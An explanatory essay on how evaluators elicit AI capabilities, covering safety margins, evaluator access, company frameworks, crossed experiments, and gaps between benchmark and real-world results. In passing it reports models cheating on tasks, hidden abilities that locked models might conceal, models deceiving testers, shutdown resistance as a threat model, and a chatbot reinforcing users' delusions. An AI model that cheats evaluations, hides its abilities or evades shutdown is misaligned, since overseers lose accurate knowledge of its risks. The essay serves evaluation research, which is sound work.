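METR's guidelines suggest, but don't require, a more demanding use of locked models, in which evaluators run the whole evaluation on one and check whether the lock lowers the final score. If it does, the procedure can miss a hidden ability.

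### Adding a safety margin

In November 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It then checked how far off that figure might be. Leaving out seven faulty or ambiguous tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting those as successes too raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

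METR also wanted a margin for the models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months. It simulated many plausible growth rates based on past models, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models 60 days earlier than it appeared. Only 2.5% of the simulations exceeded the value it chose, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which is about five times the measured horizon. A simpler calculation gives a roughly similar result. If horizons double every four months, they double twice in six months plus the 60-day head start, which raises the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes to 10 hours 48 minutes.

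METR chose 20 hours as a conservative upper bound, based partly on confidential information from OpenAI. It judged that a model at that level would still be very unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down.

The margin is reliable only if the trend behind it continues. METR had been making such forecasts for about eight months, and it warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. The calculation also allows mainly for better models, not for better elicitation of this one. To address elicitation, METR tried other scaffolds, which did worse, and asked OpenAI what it knew. The gain METR found in its 2024 experiment with GPT-4 was too uncertain to use as a general margin.

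METR's confidence also rested on treating a benchmark score as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well in messy real situations as on benchmarks. For example, models that could solve hour-long programming challenges had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. This gap provides an informal second margin, though it could shrink if developers make agents more reliable outside the laboratory.

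### Models that outsiders can't fully test

METR evaluated the model over about two weeks in November 2025. It received an early version on the 4th and another on the 7th. On the 11th, it learned that the second version was final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. This schedule left little time for the cycles of tuning and checking that METR's guidelines describe.

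An outside evaluator also has to trust the developer about c\*. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared every elicitation technique and internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR accepted these statements without verifying them. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR said the company's review didn't change its conclusions.

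Most researchers get no early access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model became the first to complete The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

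AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at another point in the model's training, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, either improvement alone could be due to luck. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also found that the April version, which Glasswing participants received, was much stronger than an earlier one. The earlier version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend. The April version was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

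Some people had dismissed Mythos Preview as no better than GPT-5.5 based on results from a weaker model with the same name. Epoch AI worked from public evidence, including values it read off AISI's published charts. An ordinary researcher could have checked its reasoning but could not have run the model.

Access to fine-tuning is narrowing too. According to OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, organisations that had never fine-tuned its models lost the option to start doing so in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to create new fine-tuning jobs through the self-serve platform from 6 January 2027. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that the company says more advanced models make fine-tuning less necessary. That may be true for a business building a customer-service assistant, but evaluators still need fine-tuning to find out what a model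 can do when its usual behaviour is removed. Unless OpenAI makes separate arrangements with them, independent evaluators will have to rely on prompts and scaffolds for its closed models.

### Whether companies should test their strongest versions

Developers don't face these restrictions, which is one reason to expect more of them. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should train special versions of each model to show how capable someone could make it in a dangerous field, such as designing biological weapons. Without such versions, he writes, companies underestimate the risks. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and he found limited evidence that it was following through. OpenAI did train such a version in the gpt-oss experiment.

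One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on its release date, because people keep building better scaffolds for it. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. The objection is a good reason to add a safety margin, but companies should still test the versions they can test today.

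Cost is a more practical difficulty. The gpt-oss experiment assumed a computing budget in the millions and relied on OpenAI's own training methods and data that took experts to assemble. Even OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days when METR (2025) reviewed its plans. METR made seven recommendations about elicitation and judged that OpenAI had adopted five. Smaller evaluators have to leave out far more, and the International Network says which steps they should put first is still an open question.

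A ceiling can also be unrealistic. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional cybersecurity set at least once. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts unnoticed, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably reveal the attacker. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even Mythos Preview's successes don't show that it could break into a well-defended company. Evaluators should state which adversary a ceiling applies to, since a low-effort test would be no more realistic for a determined attacker.

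Some companies have partly stopped trying to prove that their models' upper limit is low. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. They rely on filters and on protecting the weights instead. This makes elicitation less important for that threshold, but not for the next one, because the same companies still claim that their models would not give states a similar boost.

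### What company frameworks and the EU code require

OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous under its Preparedness Framework, which considers more than test scores. According to a passage that METR quotes, the decision also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how robust the evaluation methods were. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore read how hard OpenAI tried to draw out gpt-oss's capabilities, and that its results were mostly below those of o3, an older model that OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" threshold, but they can't check where that threshold lies.

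The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, sets a more explicit standard for elicitation. Its safety chapter applies to models that could pose large-scale risks. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Examples of elicitation methods include extra computing power, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

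The code allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. This seems sensible for a small model far from a dangerous level. For a model closer to that level, a low score from weak elicitation can't rule out much, so the exception should rarely apply.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. METR (2025) has drafted a sample company framework, based largely on the code, that combines state-of-the-art elicitation with safety margins and requires testing at fixed points during development.

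In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the standard with what eight developers had published about their latest models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several elicitation methods. Anthropic and OpenAI tested versions trained not to refuse, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may have used such methods without reporting them, but outsiders could not tell how close their scores were to the models' upper limits.

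## Whether separate gaps can be combined into one figure

An older model, a poor scaffold and a small budget can each lower a score. Multiplying their separately measured effects gives the total loss only if each effect stays the same size whatever the other settings are. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit measured how far published studies lag behind the frontier, give an example in which nine downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The example shows how several modest losses could combine into a huge one, but most of the nine figures don't measure what their labels suggest.

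### Nine downgrades on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a problem if its fix passes the project's hidden tests. The example starts with Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting and removes one advantage at a time. Each step has a *retained fraction*, the score after the step divided by the score before it. Multiplying the nine fractions gives about 0.123, so the final configuration scores about an eighth as high as the original.

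| Downgrade | Score before and after | Retained fraction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning off | 80.8% → 72.5% | 0.90 | Opus 4.6 with reasoning, Opus 4 without |
| 2. Lower tier | 72.5% → 63.7% | 0.88 | Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 3. Weaker scaffold | 63.7% → 33.6% | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent |
| 4. No tools | 33.6% → 23.2% | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both in SWE-agent |
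| 5. Previous version | 23.2% → 16.7% | 0.72 | Scaled from two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 6. Another company's model | 16.7% → 15.0% | 0.90 | A softened ratio between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 7. Plain prompt | 15.0% → 13.0% | 0.87 | Maths and reasoning benchmarks |
| 8. One answer, not a vote among several | 13.0% → 11.7% | 0.90 | Maths and reasoning benchmarks |
| 9. Small budget | 11.7% → 10.5% | 0.90 | Typical budgets in other studies |

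These scores end at 10.5%, not 9.9%. Most of the difference comes from step 5, where the cited comparison gives a fraction of 0.68 instead of 0.72. With 0.68, the chain ends at about 10%.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe the first three steps as measured and the other six as bounded estimates based on the nearest published experiments. But even the measured steps change the model. Step 1 replaces Opus 4.6 with Opus 4, which they use elsewhere in the paper as an example of a full model generation, yet they attribute the whole drop to reasoning.

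Step 3 is the largest, but the scaffold may explain little of it. Anthropic reported 33.4% for the older release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49.0% for the newer one. If the SWE-agent run used the older release, its 33.6% almost matches Anthropic's figure for that model, and nearly all of the drop from 63.7% comes from the change of model. Step 5 would then subtract the difference between the two releases a second time.

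Step 4 compares two companies' models in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, so it doesn't remove any tools. The result also depends on the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), an analysis of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, lists GPT-4o at 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6% in SWE-agent. Using either of those GPT-4o scores would put the retained fraction above 1.

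Six of the nine steps therefore change the model, three of them intentionally. The last three change only the configuration. Together, these three keep about 70% of the score, and none of them comes from an experiment on SWE-bench Verified. The example is therefore very weak evidence about the size of the elicitation gap on this benchmark.

The first four steps link measured results. One tested system scored 80.8% and another scored 23.2%, whatever the reasons for the difference. The last five steps multiply the 23.2% by fractions from elsewhere, and the errors in those fractions compound. If all six estimated fractions were 10% too low, the final score would be 17.5% instead of 9.9%, and if all six were 10% too high, it would be 5.3%.

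Gringras and Salahshoor offer the example only as an illustration and say its main simplification is treating the steps as independent. They note that one setting can make up for another, as extra reasoning time can for a missing scaffold. In another diagram, they limit the score to the lowest of nine ceilings. Applied to the same fractions, that rule would give a final score of about 43%.

The starting score is also open to question. In an online exchange, ofirpress, a co-creator of SWE-bench, put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 93.9%, while gwd relayed complaints that models have memorised the solutions and that many of the tests reject correct ones.

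### Why the order of upgrades matters

Suppose a tester runs an old and a new model in a weak and a strong scaffold, with these invented results:

| | Weak scaffold | Strong scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

Starting from 20%, the new model alone adds 20 points and the strong scaffold alone adds 10. Together they add 60. Perhaps the strong scaffold lets a model run tests, but only the new model can usually work out from a failed test what to change. The extra gain is the *interaction*:

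interaction = 80 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 30 points.

How many points each upgrade adds depends on which comes first. If the tester upgrades the model first, the model adds 20 points and the scaffold then adds 40. If the tester upgrades the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 points and the model then adds 50. By definition, the old model's elicitation gap is 10 points, and the model gap is the remaining 50.

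Averaging over both orders gives the model (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 points and the scaffold (10 + 40) / 2 = 25. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It divides the 60 points without favouring either order, but it doesn't predict the gain from a single upgrade. Someone with the old model and the weak scaffold who can replace only the scaffold gains 10 points, not 25.

Multiplying retained fractions can misstate the total loss. With the weak scaffold, the old model's score is 20/40 = 0.5 of the new model's. With the old model, the weak scaffold's score is 20/30 = 0.67 of the strong scaffold's. The product is 0.33, but the true fraction is 20/80 = 0.25, so multiplying underestimates the loss. If the tester instead measures each downgrade separately from the new model with the strong scaffold, the fractions are 30/80 and 40/80, and their product of 0.19 overestimates the loss. The product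 is sure to be right only if the tester measures the second downgrade with the first already in place.

Upgrades can also overlap. If a better model and a better scaffold mostly prevent the same mistakes, either alone might raise the score from 20% to 40%, and both together only to 45%. Each upgrade, added alone to the weak setup, gives a fraction of 20/40, or 0.5. Multiplying the two fractions gives 0.25, but the true combined fraction is 20/45, or 0.44. Such overlaps among the nine downgrades would make the 9.9% figure too low.

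### How large interactions are in practice

Whether two upgrades interact depends partly on the scale. Bulut uses a logistic scale, like the one behind METR's time horizons, on which an upgrade adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of success. For example, two upgrades could each raise a score from 12% to 27% alone and to 50% together. They interact in percentage points, adding 15 each but 38 together, but they don't interact on the logistic scale. The invented two-by-two example has an interaction on both scales, since adding the two effects on the logistic scale would predict 53% for the new model in the strong scaffold, while its score in the example is 80%.

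Public leaderboards contain little evidence about how models and scaffolds interact. Of the 111 models in Bulut's data, 93 appear with only one scaffold, so a high score could come from either the model or the scaffold. In a subset of 35 runs where ten models and ten scaffolds overlap, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. These shares are imprecise, and the 5% includes random variation between runs. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that model and scaffold effects add up on the logistic scale, but the departure from additivity was small.

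Bulut then predicted the scores of 36 runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. These predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Predictions made by adding average model and scaffold effects in percentage points were off by 13.7. But predictions that used just the average of the same model's other runs were off by 7.2, so knowing the scaffold didn't improve accuracy.

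Other studies disagree about how much interactions matter. Bulut cites Ge and colleagues, who found that model and scaffold abilities add without interacting, and Liu and colleagues, who found significant interactions in six of nine comparisons on SWE-bench. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on a small model answering questions that require several facts. Adding the five separate effects predicted held-out combinations better than also including interactions between pairs. This supports adding effects within one scaffold and one benchmark.

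A scaffold's effect can depend heavily on the benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured safe behaviour and found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's average effect. If capability scores vary in the same way, fractions from maths benchmarks, like those in steps 7 and 8, are poor estimates for a coding benchmark.

### How picking the best result overstates capability

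Multiplying too many losses can make a tested system look worse than it is, while picking the highest of many noisy results makes it look better. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each tries it ten times. The luckiest model will get about 7.9 right on average, so a tester who picks the best model for each question would report about 79%, even though every model's true rate is 50%.

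In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how well 21 models could do on 16 benchmarks if an *oracle* sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They ran each model ten times per question. To correct for luck, they measured how the oracle's apparent score fell as the number of attempts grew, and extrapolated to an unlimited number. They compared the results with those from a second method, a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each AI model's strengths by topic.

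The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. The oracle averaged 89.4% before the correction and 88.8% after it, so most of its advantage was real. The correction was larger on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where the best model scored 35.8%. It lowered the oracle's score there from 53.6% to 49.1%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was luck. The corrected figures are uncertain, because the extrapolation needed about 50 attempts per question to follow the expected curve in Fowler and colleagues' simulations.

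Even the corrected score depends on knowing in advance which model is best for each question. Fowler and colleagues' highest figure, an average of 95.2%, requires stronger assumptions. It counts a question as solved if any model gets it right in any of ten attempts, and it relies on a perfect judge to pick out the correct answer at no cost. On GPQA Diamond, this method reaches 100% with one attempt per model, but the questions have four options, so 21 random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time. The average score rises by 12.8 points and errors fall by 82% on average, but the paper's subtitle describes the 82% as the share of model performance that benchmarks miss.

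The same problem affects testers who improve a scaffold one change at a time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the bias for a harmful change. If a change lowers the true score by 3 points and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the change will still seem to help about one time in six. When it does, the apparent gain averages about 1.6 points. If the effects are additive, a tester who kept five such changes would record a gain of about 8 points while making the system about 15 points worse. A final test on held-out tasks would reveal the mistake.

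### An experiment that would measure a combined gap

A tester can measure the whole gap directly, without multiplying separate gaps together, by running the configuration under test and the strongest available one on the same tasks. Dividing the total between causes requires a *crossed* experiment, which tests every combination of the settings.

For one model upgrade and one scaffold upgrade, the tester should measure every pairing of the old and new models with the old and new scaffolds, four in all. Each pairing should have the same tasks, grading and token budget, with several attempts per task. The tester should also tune each pairing with equal effort, because otherwise the effect of extra tuning on one pairing could look like an interaction between model and scaffold.

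An interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it combines the errors of four scores. With the invented results above, one attempt at each of 50 tasks per cell would give a 95% margin of error of about 24 points on the 30-point interaction. With 500 tasks, the margin would be about 8 points. Using the same tasks in every cell would probably narrow both margins. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues crossed four scaffolds with three models in their small TAU-bench experiment and found that the scaffold explained more of the variation than the model did. Because they used so few tasks, they interpret this only as a ranking of the two.

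Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard runs cost an average of about $1.84 each. At that price, five attempts at 500 tasks in each of four cells would cost about $18,000. Testing every combination of the nine settings in the SWE-bench example would take 2⁹ = 512 configurations and 1.28 million attempts, and would cost about $2.4 million. The strongest configurations usually cost more than average. Some combinations can't exist, since an old model may have no reasoning mode.

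Testers can save money by leaving out some combinations of model and scaffold. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models and six scaffolds in which only 30% or 60% of the pairs had been run. Predictions for the missing pairs were off by about 5 points when interactions between model and scaffold were small and by 14 to 15 points when they were large. Running more pairs improved the predictions, while adding tasks helped little.

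The combinations that remain must overlap because, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* explains, results from a scaffold used on only one benchmark can't show whether the scaffold is good in general or just suits that benchmark. But a large crossed experiment is feasible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* combined six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks in 60,112 observations. For capability, crossing only the model, scaffold, reasoning mode and token budget at two levels each would take 16 configurations and cost about $74,000 at Kapoor and colleagues' average price.

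## Whether a gap found in one setting predicts another

Even a large crossed experiment measures gaps only on the tasks it includes. Readers usually want to know about other tasks, what people can do with the system, or how it behaves. There is little evidence that gaps on the tested tasks predict any of these. In one comparison, a larger budget added 19 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score for attacking computer systems but only 3 to its score for investigating attacks, while GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations.

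Suppose a stronger configuration, c′, replaces an ordinary one, c. If S(m, c, A) is the score of model m on a set of tasks A, then

gain(A) = S(m, c′, A) − S(m, c, A).

If gain(A) is 15 points, a reader might infer that the gain on another set, B, is also about 15 points, or only that it is positive. A gain of 3 points on B would refute the first inference but not the second. A reader might also infer that the model that gained most on A will gain most on B.

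When people use the system, S is their own success rate, which depends on what they type and what they do with the reply. For conduct, such as flattering users or breaking rules, the subtraction is meaningful only after someone decides which configuration counts as stronger.

### Attack and defence with the same budget

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran the same models on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 39 capture-the-flag challenges. In BOTS v1, an agent searches a fictional company's security records to answer 31 questions about two attacks on the company. Both tests used the same ReAct scaffold, except for the tools. Most attempts had a spending limit of $2.10, and the researchers used the logs to work out what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80. The table gives the gains from the higher limit in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

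| Model | Cybench, $0.80 → full budget | Gain | BOTS v1, $0.80 → full budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% → 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

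Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack performance improves with budget, while defence depends more on disciplined searching. The results for Opus and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit this conclusion, but those for GPT-5.5 don't. The results for DeepSeek v4 Pro are inconclusive because its Cybench runs had a limit of only $0.75.

Another explanation is that models gain where they have room to improve. Opus had already reached 91% on BOTS v1 by $0.80, and GPT-5.5 had reached 92% on Cybench. DeepSeek v4 Flash is the main evidence against this. It had 27 points left to gain on BOTS v1, but with its limit doubled to $4.20, it scored 73.9% instead of 73.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the agent didn't use the extra money. The run with the higher limit cost $39.29 in total, compared with $43.50 for the other, and 14 of its 93 attempts ran into a separate limit of 250 messages.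 The result therefore doesn't rule out that more work would have raised the score.

Memorised answers may also hide some of the effect of budget on defence. On BOTS v1, which dates from 2017, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 50.0% when given only the questions and no tools. Recalling an answer uses almost none of the budget, so a larger budget can't add to those points.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two benchmarks moved in opposite directions after the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check in July 2026. Its Cybench score rose from 9.4%, when it refused 106 of 117 attempts, to 87.2%, while its BOTS v1 score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same pattern, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower on both benchmarks after the check. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the changes to verification alone, because the runs took place on different dates and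 OpenAI may have changed its systems in between.

### When tools help

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in the effect of tools. Each of 11 models made forecasts about scientific research, both from the prompt alone and as an agent that could search a folder of earlier evidence and analyse it with Python, but couldn't go online. The agents could use up to 50 messages.

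| Task family | What a model has to predict | Average effect of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | A professor's later papers and research fields | From near zero to about two thirds correct |
| Citations | How often new papers will be cited | About 10 points |
| Awards | A paper's award level at a conference | Little change |
| SOTA | The range in which a model's benchmark score falls | Little change, with scores already near the maximum |

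The Faculty result is so large partly because the folder held the professors' earlier papers and the prompt didn't. The tools gave the models facts they needed, which is different from helping them reason. Some Faculty questions offer five options, so random guessing would get about a fifth of those right. A score near zero suggests models working from the prompt alone often declined to choose, picked "none", or answered in a form the grader rejected.

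A tester who saw only the Faculty result would greatly overestimate how much tools help on Awards, even though the same researchers wrote both question sets and ran them in the same scaffold. The agents often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer, so a wrong prediction can waste a lot of compute.

### Whether gains depend on checking

One hypothesis that might explain these differences is that tools and budget help most when a model can check its own work. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p. The model accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, and it keeps trying until it accepts something. If the attempts are independent, the final answer is right with probability

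P = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f).

If a model answers correctly on 20% of attempts (p = 0.2) and accepts 90% of its right answers (a = 0.9) and 10% of its wrong ones (f = 0.1), retrying until it accepts an answer raises its success rate (P) to 69%. If it accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, P equals p, however many retries it is allowed.

Cybench fits the hypothesis because a hidden flag has a recognisable format and a failed exploit produces no flag, so f is close to zero. Awards fits too, because nothing in the folder reveals what a committee later decided. The HealthBench plateau also fits, since a model has no obvious way to test its own medical advice. Ye and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro read 1,759 agent transcripts. In the successful ones, the agent typically found the relevant record and checked it before answering. But Gemini used a separate rubric for correct runs, so its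 descriptions can't show that checking caused the success.

Other results fit less well. On Faculty, the tools raised p itself by supplying the evidence. On BOTS v1, the scaffold revealed a hint after each wrong answer, so agents didn't have to detect their own mistakes. DeepSeek v4 Flash still gained nothing from a larger budget. Coding agents can test their code by running it, but in AISI's experiments a larger budget barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The ability to check answers may be necessary for large gains from retrying, but the model also needs some chance of finding the answer and room to improve its score.

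### From the model to the patient

None of these tests includes a user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the medical-advice trial that Reiter used as his example of a study on superseded models. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read scenarios about symptoms at home. They had to choose one of five responses, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

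The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly web search. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
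| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people with a model | No significant difference from people with a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as for people with a model (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Reiter's post gives figures such as 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o as users' success rates, but in the paper they are intervals for the average number of relevant conditions that people named.

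GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user added symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

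People often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if people had chosen from the suggestions at random.

These figures show why a stronger configuration might not help much. At most 34.5% of GPT-4o's users named a relevant condition. Even if all of them got it from the chatbot, they make up only about 53% of the users whose conversations included one. If a better configuration mentioned a relevant condition every time and users passed on the same share, their success rate would be at most about 53%, still far below the model's 94.7%. More reasoning can't recover a symptom the user never typed, and a longer answer may give the user more wrong suggestions to choose from.

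A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation might help more, because it could help people at both steps. A test that gives the model the whole scenario would miss most of that benefit, because the model would have nothing to ask about. Testing the model alone can therefore underestimate the value of a configuration change as well as overestimate it.

Differences between the models didn't carry over to their users either. When tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right response 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for a trial. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored over 80% where their users had scored under 20% in the trial. Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition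 in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and people somewhat. It counted an answer as right if any condition listed was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had an advantage. Participants were also acting out a scenario, not worrying about their own health. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

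### From the model to the programmer

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI, even though professional programmers can test what a model gives them and so might lose less of its ability than patients do. The study followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models in early 2025.

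Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered whether weak elicitation explained their result. The developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI, and in normal use of Cursor the model generates only a few thousand tokens. More tokens or a better scaffold might have made the output more reliable. But earlier studies had found that AI saved time with similarly few tokens, so Becker and colleagues classed the effect of elicitation as unclear.

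Reliability mattered because the developers had to deal with every bad suggestion. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation. Such code might pass a benchmark that checks only whether it works, but a developer would still have to add what was missing. Better elicitation could save developers time by producing fewer bad suggestions, but a higher benchmark score alone wouldn't show that it had.

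In August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wider use, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that, with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR's follow-up probably understates how much AI helps. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Even a precise result wouldn't have isolated the effect of elicitation, because the models, the tools and most of the developers had all changed.

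### From accuracy to conduct

The API was slightly more accurate than the chatbot in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but that doesn't mean it behaves better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the ChatGPT interface and half through the API versions that OpenAI provides for testing ChatGPT's behaviour. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who showed signs of mania or asked about conspiracies, among other themes. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

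GPT-4o averaged 12.7 on the scale of harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 in the chatbot. It also referred users to help about 40 times as often in the chatbot. GPT-5 scored 1.95 for harmful behaviour through the API and 2.26 in the chatbot, a difference that chance could easily explain. An API test would have made GPT-4o look more harmful than it was in the chatbot, but would have been about right for GPT-5.

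The audit had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and its two graders agreed only moderately. GPT-4o at first reinforced delusions less in the chatbot than through the API, but after about 15 turns it did so equally in both. The API results also changed over time. When another project tested GPT-5 through the same API name in August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour about tenfold. By October, protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues can't say what OpenAI had changed.

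Scaffolds can also affect conduct. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) used a simulated bank with a 40-section manual based largely on EU law. Four open-weight models each handled the same 156 customer cases in five scaffolds. A case counted as correct if the agent took no forbidden action, sent no forbidden message and did everything the manual required.

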